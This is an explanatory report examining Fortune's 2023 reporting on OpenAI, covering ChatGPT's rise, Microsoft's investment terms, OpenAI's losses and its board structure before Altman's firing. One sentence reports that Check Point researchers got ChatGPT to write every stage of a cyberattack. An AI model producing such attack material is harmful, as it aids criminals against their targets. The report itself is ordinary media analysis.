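# Fortune magazine's reporting on OpenAI in 2023, from ChatGPT to the board crisis

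## What did Fortune report about ChatGPT's rise?

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. It started in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, with money pledged by Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Reid Hoffman and other technology investors, and set up a for-profit arm in 2019. On 30 November 2022 it released ChatGPT, a free chatbot that answers questions and writes essays, recipes or computer code when users type requests. Fortune is an American business magazine, best known for the Fortune 500, its yearly ranking of the largest US companies by revenue.

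Two of Fortune's cover stories in 2023 were about OpenAI. Jeremy Kahn, the magazine's AI editor, wrote *The inside story of ChatGPT* (2023), which went online on 25 January, with additional reporting by Michal Lev-Ram and Jessica Mathews. Lev-Ram and Kylie Robison wrote *Who is Mira Murati?* (2023), a profile of OpenAI's chief technology officer published on 5 October. Fortune also ran shorter pieces and newsletters around both stories. On 5 December 2022, less than a week after ChatGPT's launch, Carpenter (2022) had already reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution. Should Google be worried?* that more than a million people had tried the chatbot.

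Fortune's website also carries work that Fortune did not produce. Its ChatGPT stories for January 2023 include a computer scientist's article from The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers, alongside staff pieces. Its CEO Daily newsletter of 25 January, Meyer and Murray's *The upside to A.I. assistants is boundless* (2023), links to an Associated Press item in the same list as staff stories. Because these syndicated stories appear under the Fortune logo, a reader who arrives from a search engine can easily credit them to the magazine. They show what the Associated Press or The Conversation found, so only the staff stories are evidence of Fortune's own reporting.

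### The chatbot that nearly stayed on the shelf

Kahn opened the January cover story by suggesting that ChatGPT might do for AI what Netscape Navigator did for the internet. Web browsers existed by 1990, but most people discovered the internet only when Navigator arrived in 1994. The comparison was about public attention more than invention, since chatbots had existed before ChatGPT but this was the one that non-specialists took up. Netscape soon lost the browser market, and Kahn raised the possibility that OpenAI would also open the door for others and then drop out. Alan Murray, Fortune's chief executive, called the comparison correct in that morning's newsletter and asked readers to remember what happened to Netscape. The comparison has held up very well as to public attention, though OpenAI has not dropped out so far.

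Kahn reported that more than a million people had played with ChatGPT within five days, a mark that took Facebook ten months to reach. The story gives no source for the million, and it counts people who had tried ChatGPT at least once, which is a much weaker measure than regular use.

Fortune's best original reporting on ChatGPT's rise is its account of how the chatbot came to exist, most of it from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder. OpenAI already had GPT-3, a large language model, which is a system trained on huge amounts of text to learn which words tend to go together. GPT-3 was powerful but hard to steer. One team proposed to improve it with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, and thought a chatbot would suit the method because conversation supplies constant feedback. They began building it in early 2022. Test users were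 lukewarm and, according to Brockman, could not tell what they were supposed to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to make expert chatbots for particular professions, ran short of suitable training data, and finally released the general version almost as a last resort. Brockman recalled the mood as "I don't know if this is going to work."

Kahn wrote that OpenAI "almost killed the project". Brockman's account is a little milder. He said the company set the product aside for a while in favour of a variant, and nobody in the story describes a decision to cancel it.

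OpenAI's executives said that ChatGPT's success surprised them. Mira Murati told Fortune it was "definitely surprising", and chief executive Sam Altman said he would have expected "one order of magnitude less of hype". Altman made his remark on stage at a venture capital event in San Francisco in mid-January, not in an interview with Kahn. Every quotation from him in the cover story comes from that event, Twitter or an old interview with Wired. Kahn treated the executives' account with some caution, writing that they "insist" the hit was accidental and that a cynic might connect the release to the large funding round OpenAI was then raising. OpenAI called the timing a coincidence, and no outsider in the story confirms either version.

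In October, Murati gave another reason for the low expectations. Staff had been using ChatGPT internally, she told Robison and Lev-Ram, and "we were not so impressed with it ourselves", because they already had GPT-4, a stronger model that the public had not yet seen. She also said that the company had expected a significant launch and prepared for one, but that the preparations became irrelevant within hours. Her account fits with Brockman's, but the testers he described were unsure what the chatbot was for, rather than comparing it with a better model.

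### What former employees said about safety

The January story is most critical of what happened to OpenAI after Altman became chief executive in 2019 and Microsoft made its first $1 billion investment. All of the criticism from inside the company is anonymous because, Kahn explained, the former employees had signed nondisclosure agreements and did not want to alienate powerful people connected with OpenAI. The replies come from named executives or from the company.

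Several current and former insiders told Kahn that OpenAI's broad research programme had narrowed to language. Some former employees said the pressure to work on language models grew substantially after Microsoft invested, partly because those models could be sold immediately. Altman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's lead scientist, defended the narrower focus as a bet on the most promising route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks.

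One former employee complained that "the focus was more, how can we create products" than how to answer the most interesting questions. Sutskever accepted that the relationship with Microsoft had created an expectation of useful products, but maintained that the core of the culture was the same. Murati defended releasing products. "You cannot build AGI by just staying in the lab," she said, and gave two examples of what OpenAI had learned only by releasing GPT-3. People used it to write software, which the company had not foreseen, and the most common malicious use was advertising spam, whereas OpenAI had mostly feared political disinformation. Brockman argued that because Microsoft already employed thousands of salespeople, OpenAI did not have to hire its own and become a different sort of company.

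Another former employee made the harshest charge, saying that Altman and Brockman paid lip service to AI safety, that it often seemed "just a fig leaf for business concerns", and that real safety worries got brushed aside. OpenAI had limited access to its image generator, DALL-E 2, for fear of misuse, but the former employee said it dropped the limits as soon as Midjourney and Stability AI released rivals. OpenAI said it widened access only after careful testing gave it confidence in its safeguards. Sutskever denied that safety had become less important. "I'd say the opposite is true," he said, explaining that every team was now responsible for safety, which had once been the job of a single team.

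DALL-E 2 is the only concrete case, and the order of events there fits both explanations. Kahn quoted two former employees directly and did not say how many others made the same complaint. Sutskever's assurance that safety work kept increasing came without a budget, a headcount or anything else a reader could check. By his account, safety belonged to a single team before a dozen researchers and other staff, many of them working on safety, left in 2021 to found the rival lab Anthropic. He does not say in the story why they left. The departures were public knowledge, but Kahn again relied on unnamed former employees for the claim that they had to do with the commercial turn.

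The critics named in the story objected to the product and its release, and had no inside knowledge of how OpenAI made decisions. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of cognitive science at New York University, warned of a flood of cheap misinformation. Maya Horowitz of the security firm Check Point said her team had got ChatGPT to write every stage of a cyberattack, from the phishing email to the malicious code. Murati said OpenAI shared the concern and was researching ways to stop its models from writing malware.

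Robison and Lev-Ram returned to safety in October, in a mostly question-and-answer interview with Murati. Lev-Ram and Abrams (2023) introduced it in Fortune's Broadsheet newsletter, in *Meet the 34-year-old CTO behind OpenAI's ChatGPT*, and explained that much of it looked at the future and Murati's part in shaping it. Asked about the drawback of competition, Murati said it was "a race to the bottom on safety". The interviewers pressed her on whether OpenAI's incentives could survive investors who wanted a return. She said she was confident in the structure, but less confident that anyone could predict what new models would be able to do. The published interview, which Fortune edited for length, does not mention the former employees or DALL-E 2, so it did not follow up on the January charges. Six weeks later, Murati briefly became OpenAI's interim chief executive.

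### Where the 100 million users came from

Robison and Lev-Ram also wrote that ChatGPT had gathered more than 100 million monthly active users in two months, "making it the fastest-growing consumer application in history". They gave no source. The figure comes from a research note that the Swiss bank UBS published on 1 February 2023, and is an outside estimate rather than a count by OpenAI. Hu (2023), in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, reported the note for Reuters and wrote that ChatGPT "is estimated to have reached" 100 million monthly users in January. UBS relied on data from Similarweb, a web traffic firm, which showed an average of about 13 million unique visitors a day. A summary of the Reuters report by a Washington think tank, ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023), adds that UBS put the number of users at 57 million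 at the end of December and called the 100 million figure only likely.

In February, Bove (2023) credited the estimate to UBS in Fortune's *The A.I. revolution is here* and wrote that it "would make" ChatGPT the fastest-growing consumer app. The article already overstated the estimate slightly, changing Hu's 100 million to "more than 100 million". By October, Fortune had dropped both the attribution to UBS and the conditional wording.

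Another estimate from the time shows how uncertain UBS's figure was. Konrad and Cai's *The A.I. Era Begins Right Now* (2023), a feature published that winter by Fortune's rival Forbes, includes a scene set in mid-January and estimates that ChatGPT had five million or more users. UBS's figure for two weeks earlier was over eleven times as high. The two may have been measuring different things, and "or more" could mean many more, but a reader of both could hardly have treated either as a fact.

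The record was already out of date when Fortune printed it in October. Meta's social network Threads, launched in July 2023, had reached 100 million users in less than a week, according to a November Verge report reposted by techyes.

OpenAI gave its own figure a month after the Murati profile. On 6 November 2023, Altman told the company's first developer conference that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users, according to Brady (2023) in *ChatGPT hits 100 million weekly users, introduces tailored AI apps*. Weekly users also count as monthly users, so Altman's figure means that ChatGPT had at least 100 million monthly users by November. It doesn't show whether ChatGPT had that many in January, as UBS thought.

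ChatGPT's growth since then has made the question seem minor. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), of 29 September 2026, mentions 1.2 billion weekly users. In early December, Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, gave the same weekly total for ChatGPT and reported more than 100 million paid subscriptions, including those of business customers. That is about the number of people UBS estimated were using the free chatbot in January 2023.

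### What other outlets had

Kahn's cover story relied on other newsrooms in places, and mostly credited them. One was Time, whose *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023) had revealed a week earlier that OpenAI's contractor Sama employed people in Kenya to label disturbing text, so that ChatGPT would produce less of it. The article, by Billy Perrigo, included the pay rates, which BigDATAwire's *OpenAI Outsourced Data Labeling to Kenyan Workers* (2023) relays as $1.32 to $1.44 an hour after tax for the lowest-paid workers, who read descriptions of child sexual abuse, torture and suicide. Kahn gave the matter one paragraph, credited to Time, that mentioned low wages and workers' mental health problems but not the rates or Sama's name. Fortune had no reporting of its own on these workers, which was a real gap in an "inside story". Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering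 the labor exploitation that powers AI* later credited Perrigo's article with energizing the debate about these labor practices.

In early December, Fortune's Carpenter asked whether Google should worry about ChatGPT. On 21 December, Grant and Metz (2022) reported in the New York Times article *A New Chat Bot Is a 'Code Red' for Google's Search Business* that Google's management had declared a "code red". One Google executive described the effort as make or break for the company's future, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *ChatGPT Is a 'Code Red' for Google's Search Business* (2022). Kahn also relayed the newspaper's later findings, including a plan for 20 new AI products, and attributed them properly. But he quoted the alarm once as a "code red" without naming the Times, and once as a "red alert" with the Times named. Kahn added accounts of OpenAI, Google's rival, from its executives and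 former staff.

Forbes reported more closely on OpenAI's daily work. Konrad and Cai sat in on a meeting at OpenAI's office where Brockman asked an exhausted team how it was holding up. They reported that ChatGPT's servers were turning users away, that the company had quietly moved some of the load onto its training supercomputer, and that longer-term work on models such as GPT-4 had become a lower priority as a result. They also cited Bill Gates's view that AI mattered as much as the PC or the internet. Kahn's story has no comparable scene from inside the company, but it includes the history of the shelved chatbot and the complaints of people who had left, which a visit hosted by OpenAI was unlikely to produce. It also draws on internal documents about the company's losses and its deal with Microsoft.

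Wired's reporter had access to Altman that Fortune never got. For *What Does OpenAI Really Want*, a profile published that autumn, the reporter followed him on a world tour, through crowds who wanted selfies and towards a meeting with Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, and used the trip to examine what the company believed it was doing. Fortune's Kahn had watched Altman from the audience in January. In October, Robison and Lev-Ram saw him collect his laptop and leave the conference room so they could interview Murati.

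## What did Fortune reveal about Microsoft's investment?

In January 2023, Jessica Mathews and Jeremy Kahn used internal documents seen by Fortune to report how OpenAI would divide its future profits, how much money it was losing, and how much Microsoft had already invested without announcing it. Their stories appeared on 10, 11 and 25 January. The first relied on unnamed sources and other outlets, and they first used the documents in the second.

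### Who had the terms first

Reuters first reported the revenue forecasts. In December 2022, *ChatGPT owner OpenAI projects $1 billion in revenue by 2024* (Dastin, Hu and Dave, 2022) cited three sources briefed on OpenAI's investor pitch as saying that the company expected $200 million in revenue in 2023 and $1 billion by 2024. In early January, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's employees and early investors could sell their holdings at a $29 billion company valuation.

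The news site Semafor broke the story of the Microsoft deal on 9 January. *Microsoft eyes $10 billion bet on ChatGPT* (2023) reported that Microsoft was in talks to invest $10 billion and would take 75% of OpenAI's profits until it recovered its money. After that, Microsoft would hold 49%, other investors 49% and OpenAI's nonprofit parent 2%. Semafor's unnamed sources also mentioned a limit on each group's profits, but the article gives no amounts.

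Early the next morning, Fortune's site carried a syndicated Bloomberg story about the talks, Bass's (2023) *Microsoft escalates talks with the chatbot threatening Google's dominance*. About four hours later, Fortune published its own article, Mathews and Kahn's (2023) *Microsoft is weighing $10 billion investment in OpenAI, sources say*. Mathews and Kahn had their own sources for the $10 billion figure but credited Semafor with publishing it first, and they relied entirely on Semafor's reporting for the profit split. They added only that OpenAI had revenue of about $35 million in 2022, was losing a lot of money, and planned to spend the new capital on computing, research and staff.

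Semafor had described the venture capital firms as part of the same funding as Microsoft's $10 billion. Mathews and Kahn explained that the firms were instead buying existing holdings from employees and other insiders in a tender offer, which brings OpenAI no new money. Only Microsoft's investment would pay for OpenAI's computers.

Fortune revealed the documents on 11 January in *Inside the structure of OpenAI's looming new investment from Microsoft and VCs*, published in Term Sheet, its newsletter about deals. This piece contains almost everything exclusive to Fortune. OpenAI declined to comment and Microsoft did not respond. Kahn's cover story of 25 January, two days after Microsoft confirmed the investment, added the later stages of repayment and a breakdown of OpenAI's costs.

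| Fact | First published by | Fortune's own evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue forecasts of $200 million for 2023 and $1 billion for 2024 | Dastin and colleagues, 15 December | Verified the 2024 figure on 10 January; documents for both by 25 January |
| $29 billion valuation in the tender offer | Wall Street Journal, early January | Verified on 10 January |
| $10 billion from Microsoft | Semafor, 9 January | Unnamed sources on 10 January, documents on 11 January |
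| 75% profit share, then 49% | Semafor, 9 January | Documents, for the 75% on 11 January and the 49% on 25 January |
| Microsoft's earlier, unannounced $2 billion | Fortune, 11 January | Documents |
| Return caps of $92 billion and $150 billion | Fortune, 11 January | Documents |
| OpenAI's projected costs and loss for 2022 | Fortune, 11 January | Documents |

Fortune credited other outlets carefully on 10 January and less carefully afterwards. The newsletter said Mathews and Kahn had reported the $10 billion the day before, but did not mention Semafor. It still credited Reuters for the 2024 forecast, while the cover story attributed both forecasts to the documents alone. Fortune had its own evidence by then, but anyone who read only the cover story would think the magazine had discovered the forecasts.

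Fortune did not say who wrote the documents or who they were for. The documents included a cap table, which lists a company's investors and their holdings, and projections from the end of 2022. Semafor's sources described documents sent to prospective investors in the preceding weeks, so Fortune may well have seen part of the same package. If so, the figures came from material OpenAI was using to pitch the deal to investors. Fortune published a chart of the terms.

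### How OpenAI would repay its investors

OpenAI had limited what investors could earn so that any extraordinary profits would go to its nonprofit. Kahn's cover story gives the fullest version of the repayment order:

1. OpenAI's first investors recover the capital they put in.
2. Microsoft takes 75% of profits until it has recovered $13 billion, made up of $1 billion from 2019, the unannounced $2 billion and the new $10 billion.
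3. Microsoft's profit share drops to 49% until it reaches its return cap of $92 billion. Other investors and employees take another 49%, up to about $150 billion.
4. Once investors reach their caps, their shares pass to the nonprofit.

By a rough calculation, OpenAI would have needed about $205 billion in profit to reach the last step. This ignores the first investors' capital, which is assumed to be small, and assumes that Microsoft pays in the full $13 billion and that the percentages and caps never change. Microsoft would recover its $13 billion by taking 75% of the first $17.3 billion or so of profit, then earn a further $92 billion by taking 49% of about the next $188 billion. OpenAI had never made a profit, and Microsoft, one of the most profitable companies in the world, had made $85 billion before tax in the previous twelve months, by Kahn's figures.

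If the $92 billion includes the $13 billion that Microsoft has already recovered, the third step takes about $161 billion of profit and the total falls to about $179 billion. Fortune's wording supports either reading. According to the newsletter, Microsoft could "make as much as $92 billion from its collective investment", which may include the $13 billion. In the cover story, Microsoft keeps its 49% until it "earns a profit of $92 billion", which suggests that the $13 billion is additional.

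The other investors, with 49%, would reach $150 billion only after about $306 billion of profit in the third step, long after Microsoft had reached its cap. Kahn did not explain whether Microsoft's 49% would go to the nonprofit as soon as Microsoft reached its cap or only once everyone had reached theirs. Under the first set of assumptions, the difference is about $58 billion.

Fortune also did not report who would receive the remaining 25% in the second step, about $4.3 billion in this example. The cover story leaves out the nonprofit's 2%, although the two 49% shares add up to only 98%. Mathews and Kahn wrote on 11 January that they could not tell whether "first close partners", the group first in line, meant OpenAI's early backers Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's foundation or some later investors. Two weeks later the cover story called them OpenAI's first investors, without explaining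 how Fortune had settled the question.

The two stories also differ on who could earn the $150 billion. The newsletter said it was the venture capitalists who took part in the tender offer, while the cover story said it was venture investors and employees generally. The cover story's version is much more plausible. *ChatGPT creator OpenAI is reportedly earning $80 million a month* (Taylor, 2023) reports that a share sale in April totaled $300 million, at a valuation of around $27 billion. If those buyers alone could earn $150 billion, their returns would be capped at 500 times their investment, but even OpenAI's first investors were capped at 100 times.

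On 23 January, Fortune's website republished a Bloomberg story about the official announcement, *It's raining money for ChatGPT company OpenAI* (Bass, 2023), which described the split differently. Its source said Microsoft would get "nearly half" of OpenAI's financial returns, up to a cap, which matches the third step but omits the second. Microsoft had not disclosed the size of its investment, but a source put it at $10 billion over several years. Two people said much of the value would be computing power on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Mathews and Kahn had raised that possibility on 10 January but could not confirm it.

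### What OpenAI lost in 2022

Fortune's figures for OpenAI's finances are valuable, but the cover story gets the most important one, the net loss, wrong. It gives the projected net loss for 2022 as $544.5 million, which was actually the total of OpenAI's projected costs. Kahn listed those costs as $416.45 million for computing and data, $89.31 million for staff and $38.75 million for other operating expenses. The newsletter had correctly given $544.5 million as the costs, alongside a projected loss of more than $508 million.

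The same figure cannot be both OpenAI's total costs and its loss, because the company had some revenue. Kahn put the revenue at just under $30 million, which would make the loss about $515 million. Most likely, somebody copied the total for costs without subtracting the revenue. Fortune later corrected a sentence about Morgan Stanley in the story but left the loss as it was. A caption in the same story also wrongly describes the company's revenue as ChatGPT's. ChatGPT was free and only a month old at the end of 2022, so it cannot have brought in $30 million that year.

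The reported figure for OpenAI's 2022 revenue also changed, from $35 million on 10 January, according to the sources, to just under $30 million on 25 January, according to the documents. The later figure was probably more accurate, since The Information, a technology news site, put the revenue at $28 million in August. Taylor cited that estimate in Fortune.

In May 2023, The Information published its own figure for the loss in *OpenAI's Losses Doubled to $540 Million as It Developed ChatGPT*, which cited three people familiar with the finances, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI weighs raising more funding after losses doubled in 2022* (2023). The Information called its figure "previously unreported", in a passage quoted in IANS's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's losses swell to $540 mn, likely to keep rising*. That was a little ungenerous to Fortune, which had printed figures of about that size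 in January, although those were projections rather than final results.

The $540 million loss is close to Kahn's $544.5 million, but the figures still don't add up. With revenue of $28 million, a loss of $540 million means costs of about $568 million, over $20 million more than in Fortune's documents. OpenAI may well have overspent in December, because every conversation with ChatGPT cost it money. The Information's sources may also have confused costs with losses.

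Taylor's article of 30 August relied on The Information for OpenAI's revenue and did not mention that Fortune had seen the company's accounts. Its headline suggested that sales of $80 million a month might "plug" the previous year's loss. Sales could do that only if costs stayed the same, and nobody had reported what OpenAI was spending in 2023.

The same $80 million a month amounts to nearly $1 billion a year, about five times the $200 million that OpenAI had expected for 2023 in the January forecasts. Reuters recalled that projection in *OpenAI on track to generate more than $1 billion revenue*. Willison (2024) quotes a New York Times passage on financial documents that put ChatGPT's revenue alone at $700 million for 2023 and the company's expected sales for 2024 at $3.7 billion. Fortune had reported the forecasts accurately, but OpenAI had badly underestimated its growth. Investors responded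 to that growth, and the NZ Herald put the company's valuation at roughly $29 billion in April 2023 and $86 billion in October.

### What came out in court

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission, later made some of the deal's terms public. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents from the case before the trial and found that Microsoft and OpenAI had closed a deal for up to $2 billion in March 2021 but had not disclosed it until January 2023. This confirms Fortune's exclusive about the undisclosed $2 billion, published twelve days before Microsoft's announcement.

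Court testimony also confirmed Fortune's $92 billion figure. On 11 May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified about a memo that the company's president, Brad Smith, had written to its board in January 2023. Nadella confirmed that Smith had projected a $92 billion return on a total investment of $13 billion, GeekWire reported. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) treated the target as a disclosure made in court that day, but Fortune had published it on 11 January 2023, and Microsoft had never disputed it. The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*.

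Testimony also helps show whether the $92 billion included Microsoft's original $13 billion. Luciano-Adams (2026) reported in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* that the agreement gave each party a "target redemption amount". The nonprofit's was $6.08 billion, exactly 100 times the $60.8 million value of the intellectual property it had contributed. A target set as a round multiple of a contribution seems to cover the whole payout, including the original capital. If Microsoft's target worked the same way, the lower estimate of $179 billion is the better one.

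David Schizer, a law professor who testified for Musk, said OpenAI needed to make $275 billion to meet everyone's targets. Fortune's two caps and the nonprofit's $6.08 billion add up to $248 billion. The remaining $27 billion may belong to the first investors, whose cap Fortune never gave. Schizer's total is consistent with Fortune's $150 billion figure but doesn't confirm it. The nonprofit's target is about 2.2% of $275 billion, close to the 2% that Semafor had reported and Kahn's cover story left out.

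Fortune's largest omission was that the caps could grow. According to Luciano-Adams, Microsoft's $92 billion cap would rise with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI had paid it. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, pointed out that the yearly increases would more than double the cap in under four years. If the 20% applied to whatever OpenAI still owed, it would add $18.4 billion in the first year. At a 49% profit share, OpenAI would then need almost $38 billion of annual profit to keep the amount owed from growing. Kahn had written that OpenAI was in essence "lending the company to Microsoft" for a period that depended on how quickly it made money, but with these increases, OpenAI might never have got the company back if it earned too slowly.

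The Information and The Economist both reported the increases in 2023, before the trial, according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online forum post. Fortune's documents may not have included them, since Microsoft's own memo put them in a footnote. But when Taylor wrote about the deal again in August, she repeated the 75% term without mentioning the increases.

The files also include a revenue target to compare with Fortune's revenue figure. Murati's notes from the time, which GeekWire found in her deposition, described $100 million in revenue as the goal people at OpenAI mentioned most in 2022. Altman had told staff that Microsoft wanted OpenAI to reach it before making the next investment, of up to $10 billion. Microsoft invested even though OpenAI's revenue, by the documents' figure, was less than a third of the target. Fortune had the revenue in January 2023 but not the target,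 so its readers could not know how far short OpenAI had fallen.

### The money that didn't depend on profit

Microsoft could also earn money from OpenAI before there were any profits to share. More than three quarters of the 2022 costs in Kahn's breakdown were for computing and data, and OpenAI trained all its models on Azure. Semafor wrote on 9 January that it was unclear whether OpenAI's cloud payments would count towards repaying Microsoft. The repayment order Fortune reported does not address these payments. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, wrote in a 2019 email quoted by GeekWire that if OpenAI succeeded, the real money would come from Azure. She also remarked that OpenAI's return cap was "larger than 90% of public companies".

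Microsoft also collects a share of OpenAI's revenue, whether or not OpenAI makes a profit. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that an existing revenue share agreement would continue, even as a restructuring removed the caps on Microsoft's returns. Quartz (2026) reported a rate of 20%, with payments through 2030 and a new limit on the total. GeekWire cited The Information's report that the limit was $38 billion. OpenAI had more than $20 billion of revenue in 2025, so a 20% share would be over $4 billion.

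None of the January 2023 stories mentions such an arrangement. On 10 January, Mathews and Kahn did discuss payments in the opposite direction, writing that they could not tell how much of Microsoft's income from selling OpenAI's models went to OpenAI. Nadella's testimony doesn't settle when the revenue share began. The Piedmont Exedra, a local news site in California, reported that he named Azure payments, a profit share and a return on Microsoft's equity as sources of income from the partnership. Quartz does not give a starting date for the 20% either, so the agreement may be missing from Fortune's reports because it did not yet exist.

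## How did Fortune explain who controlled OpenAI?

Fortune gave its fullest explanation of who controlled OpenAI on 19 November 2023, two days after the nonprofit board fired Altman. *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI* (Kahn, 2023) described a chain of four legal entities and argued that Microsoft had far more power over them than its formal position suggested.

His description takes up only a few dense sentences. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* supplies the entities' legal names, and the two articles together give this picture, from the top down:

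1. OpenAI, Inc., the original nonprofit. Its board had six seats and chose the chief executive.
2. OpenAI GP LLC, a company that the nonprofit owned outright and used to control everything below it.
3. A holding company, which belonged jointly to the nonprofit, OpenAI's employees and its venture capital investors.
4. OpenAI Global, LLC, the capped-profit company. The holding company owned most of it, and Microsoft had a minority interest.

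Anyone who invested in the holding company, or directly in OpenAI Global as Microsoft did, got a claim on profits. But the nonprofit controlled both companies through OpenAI GP, no matter how much of them others owned, so no investor had a vote on who should be chief executive.

A Fortune (2023) article of 20 November listed Microsoft as an owner of the holding company instead, but TechRepublic's account supports Kahn. The Fortune article also cited a map of the corporate structure from late 2022 that Fortune had reviewed. The financial documents behind the January stories date from about the same time. Fortune did not say when it obtained the map, but it may have had it for ten months before explaining to readers who controlled OpenAI.

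Each investor's return was capped at a multiple of its investment, up to 100 for the earliest investors and lower for later ones. Microsoft's multiple was about seven, based on the dollar cap in Fortune's January documents. The caps did not affect votes. Kahn explained that the overall structure was supposed to let OpenAI raise tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars while preventing any big technology company from controlling AGI. In 2015 the founders had worried about Google, which had recently bought the AI lab DeepMind.

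A cap on returns alone could not put OpenAI's charter ahead of investors' financial interests, because investors with capped returns still have good reason to want them quickly. OpenAI (2019) therefore also required investors and employees to sign an agreement that the charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. The paperwork opened with a big purple box to draw attention to this term.

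### What readers could have known before November

Kahn's January cover story said that the nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's intellectual property. That was accurate but much too narrow, because OpenAI had announced in 2019 that the board controlled the company itself. A reader could have inferred from that announcement that the board had the power to replace the chief executive.

A sidebar to the cover story profiled Reid Hoffman, Vinod Khosla, Elon Musk, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Shivon Zilis as a mix of directors and investors. It called Khosla an investor and noted that Musk had left the board, but did not say which of the other four were directors. McCauley and D'Angelo, who voted to fire Altman ten months later, got one sentence each. The sidebar left out Helen Toner, who voted with them. The story also did not mention that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever sat on the board.

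At a Bloomberg conference in San Francisco on 22 June 2023, Altman was asked whether the world should trust him. He answered that it shouldn't trust any one person. "The board can fire me," he said. "I think that's important." Fast Company Middle East printed the remark. Fortune's article on the same appearance, *Sam Altman says he doesn't need equity in $27 billion OpenAI* (Robison, 2023), focused on his claim to have "enough money" already. It explained that a nonprofit governed OpenAI and that Altman sat on its board, but not that the board could dismiss him.

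Two weeks earlier, Fortune had told its readers nearly the opposite. Following a Bloomberg report, Shin (2023) wrote in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public now* that Altman wanted to "maintain control" of OpenAI. He did want to avoid answering to public shareholders, but the board had control. Fortune may have told readers before November that the directors could fire him, but it didn't do so in any of these stories, where readers would most expect to find it. When Fortune (2024) recalled his remark in January 2024, Altman added, "The board did that."

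### Could a director own part of OpenAI?

Kahn wrote that none of OpenAI's six board members could have a financial interest in the company. Fortune's article of 20 November repeated the claim, which was almost certainly wrong. Rules OpenAI published in 2019 allowed a minority of directors to hold financial stakes at any one time, but those directors could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts.

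There is little sign that OpenAI later tightened the rule. In June 2023 Robison wrote that Altman had originally given up equity to preserve the board's "majority independence". Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of OpenAI's later restructuring, also lists an independent board majority among the old structure's commitments.

The board's membership supports the same reading. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* lists three employees, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, and three independent directors, Toner, D'Angelo and McCauley. Employees commonly held rights to a share of OpenAI's profits, as Kahn explained in the same article, and his January story said venture capitalists hoped to buy holdings from people including executives and founders. A minority of a six-member board is at most two people. Altman said he had no stake apart from an "immaterial" interest through his former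 employer, the startup investor Y Combinator, so Brockman and Sutskever could both have held stakes without exceeding that limit.

Brockman revealed at the 2026 trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with a ban on directors owning any stake in the company, though it doesn't prove what he owned in November 2023. Kahn's version made the board look more detached from OpenAI's commercial success than it was.

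### The argument about Microsoft

Kahn thought that dependence on Microsoft had defeated the whole design. Only Microsoft had given OpenAI significant cash and resources directly. Semafor reported that Microsoft had handed over just a fraction of the $13 billion so far, so Nadella could hold back the next instalment. A worldwide chip shortage also made it hard for OpenAI to move its models out of Microsoft's data centers.

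If Nadella cut off OpenAI's computers, the company could sue, but Kahn expected the damage to come before the case got to court. In the longer term, Microsoft could buy models from another AI company, such as Cohere or Mistral. Kahn said OpenAI's structure had been "basically a time bomb" since Altman took Microsoft's first billion dollars in 2019.

Some of the numbers behind this argument were unreliable. Kahn wrote that revenue of $1 billion in 2023 would be ten times what OpenAI had expected in January, but by the forecast in his own cover story it would be five times. He also wrote that OpenAI had "tens of millions of paying customers". Even ten million ChatGPT Plus subscribers, at $20 a month, would have paid $200 million a month, and Kahn put OpenAI's entire monthly revenue at about $80 million. He also repeated the mistaken figure for the 2022 loss. The argument still holds, because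 OpenAI plainly could not have replaced Microsoft's computers in a few days.

Kahn's claim that Microsoft's control "wasn't codified in any formal governance mechanism" now looks less accurate. Documents from Musk's lawsuit, which GeekWire examined, show that Microsoft had held approval rights over "Major Decisions" since 2019. These included changes to OpenAI's structure, payments to investors, and any merger or dissolution. Such decisions needed the consent of investors who together had contributed most of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of it, so it could block them by itself. The powers GeekWire lists do not include choosing the chief executive, so Kahn was right about that decision.

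He also said little about how a fight would have hurt Microsoft. Nadella testified that the company had taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI" and diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams, according to GeekWire. Microsoft was selling OpenAI's technology to its own customers, so cutting off the supply would have hurt those customers as well. Hiring OpenAI's staff was a better threat. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement but acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft.

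### Authority and leverage

The day after Kahn's article, Fortune published one that appeared to contradict it. *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (Confino, 2023) quoted Karen Brenner of New York University's business school, who said the board "can essentially take decisions unilaterally". Unlike shareholders in an ordinary company, OpenAI's investors could not vote out directors who made bad decisions, even if those decisions put the company's survival at risk.

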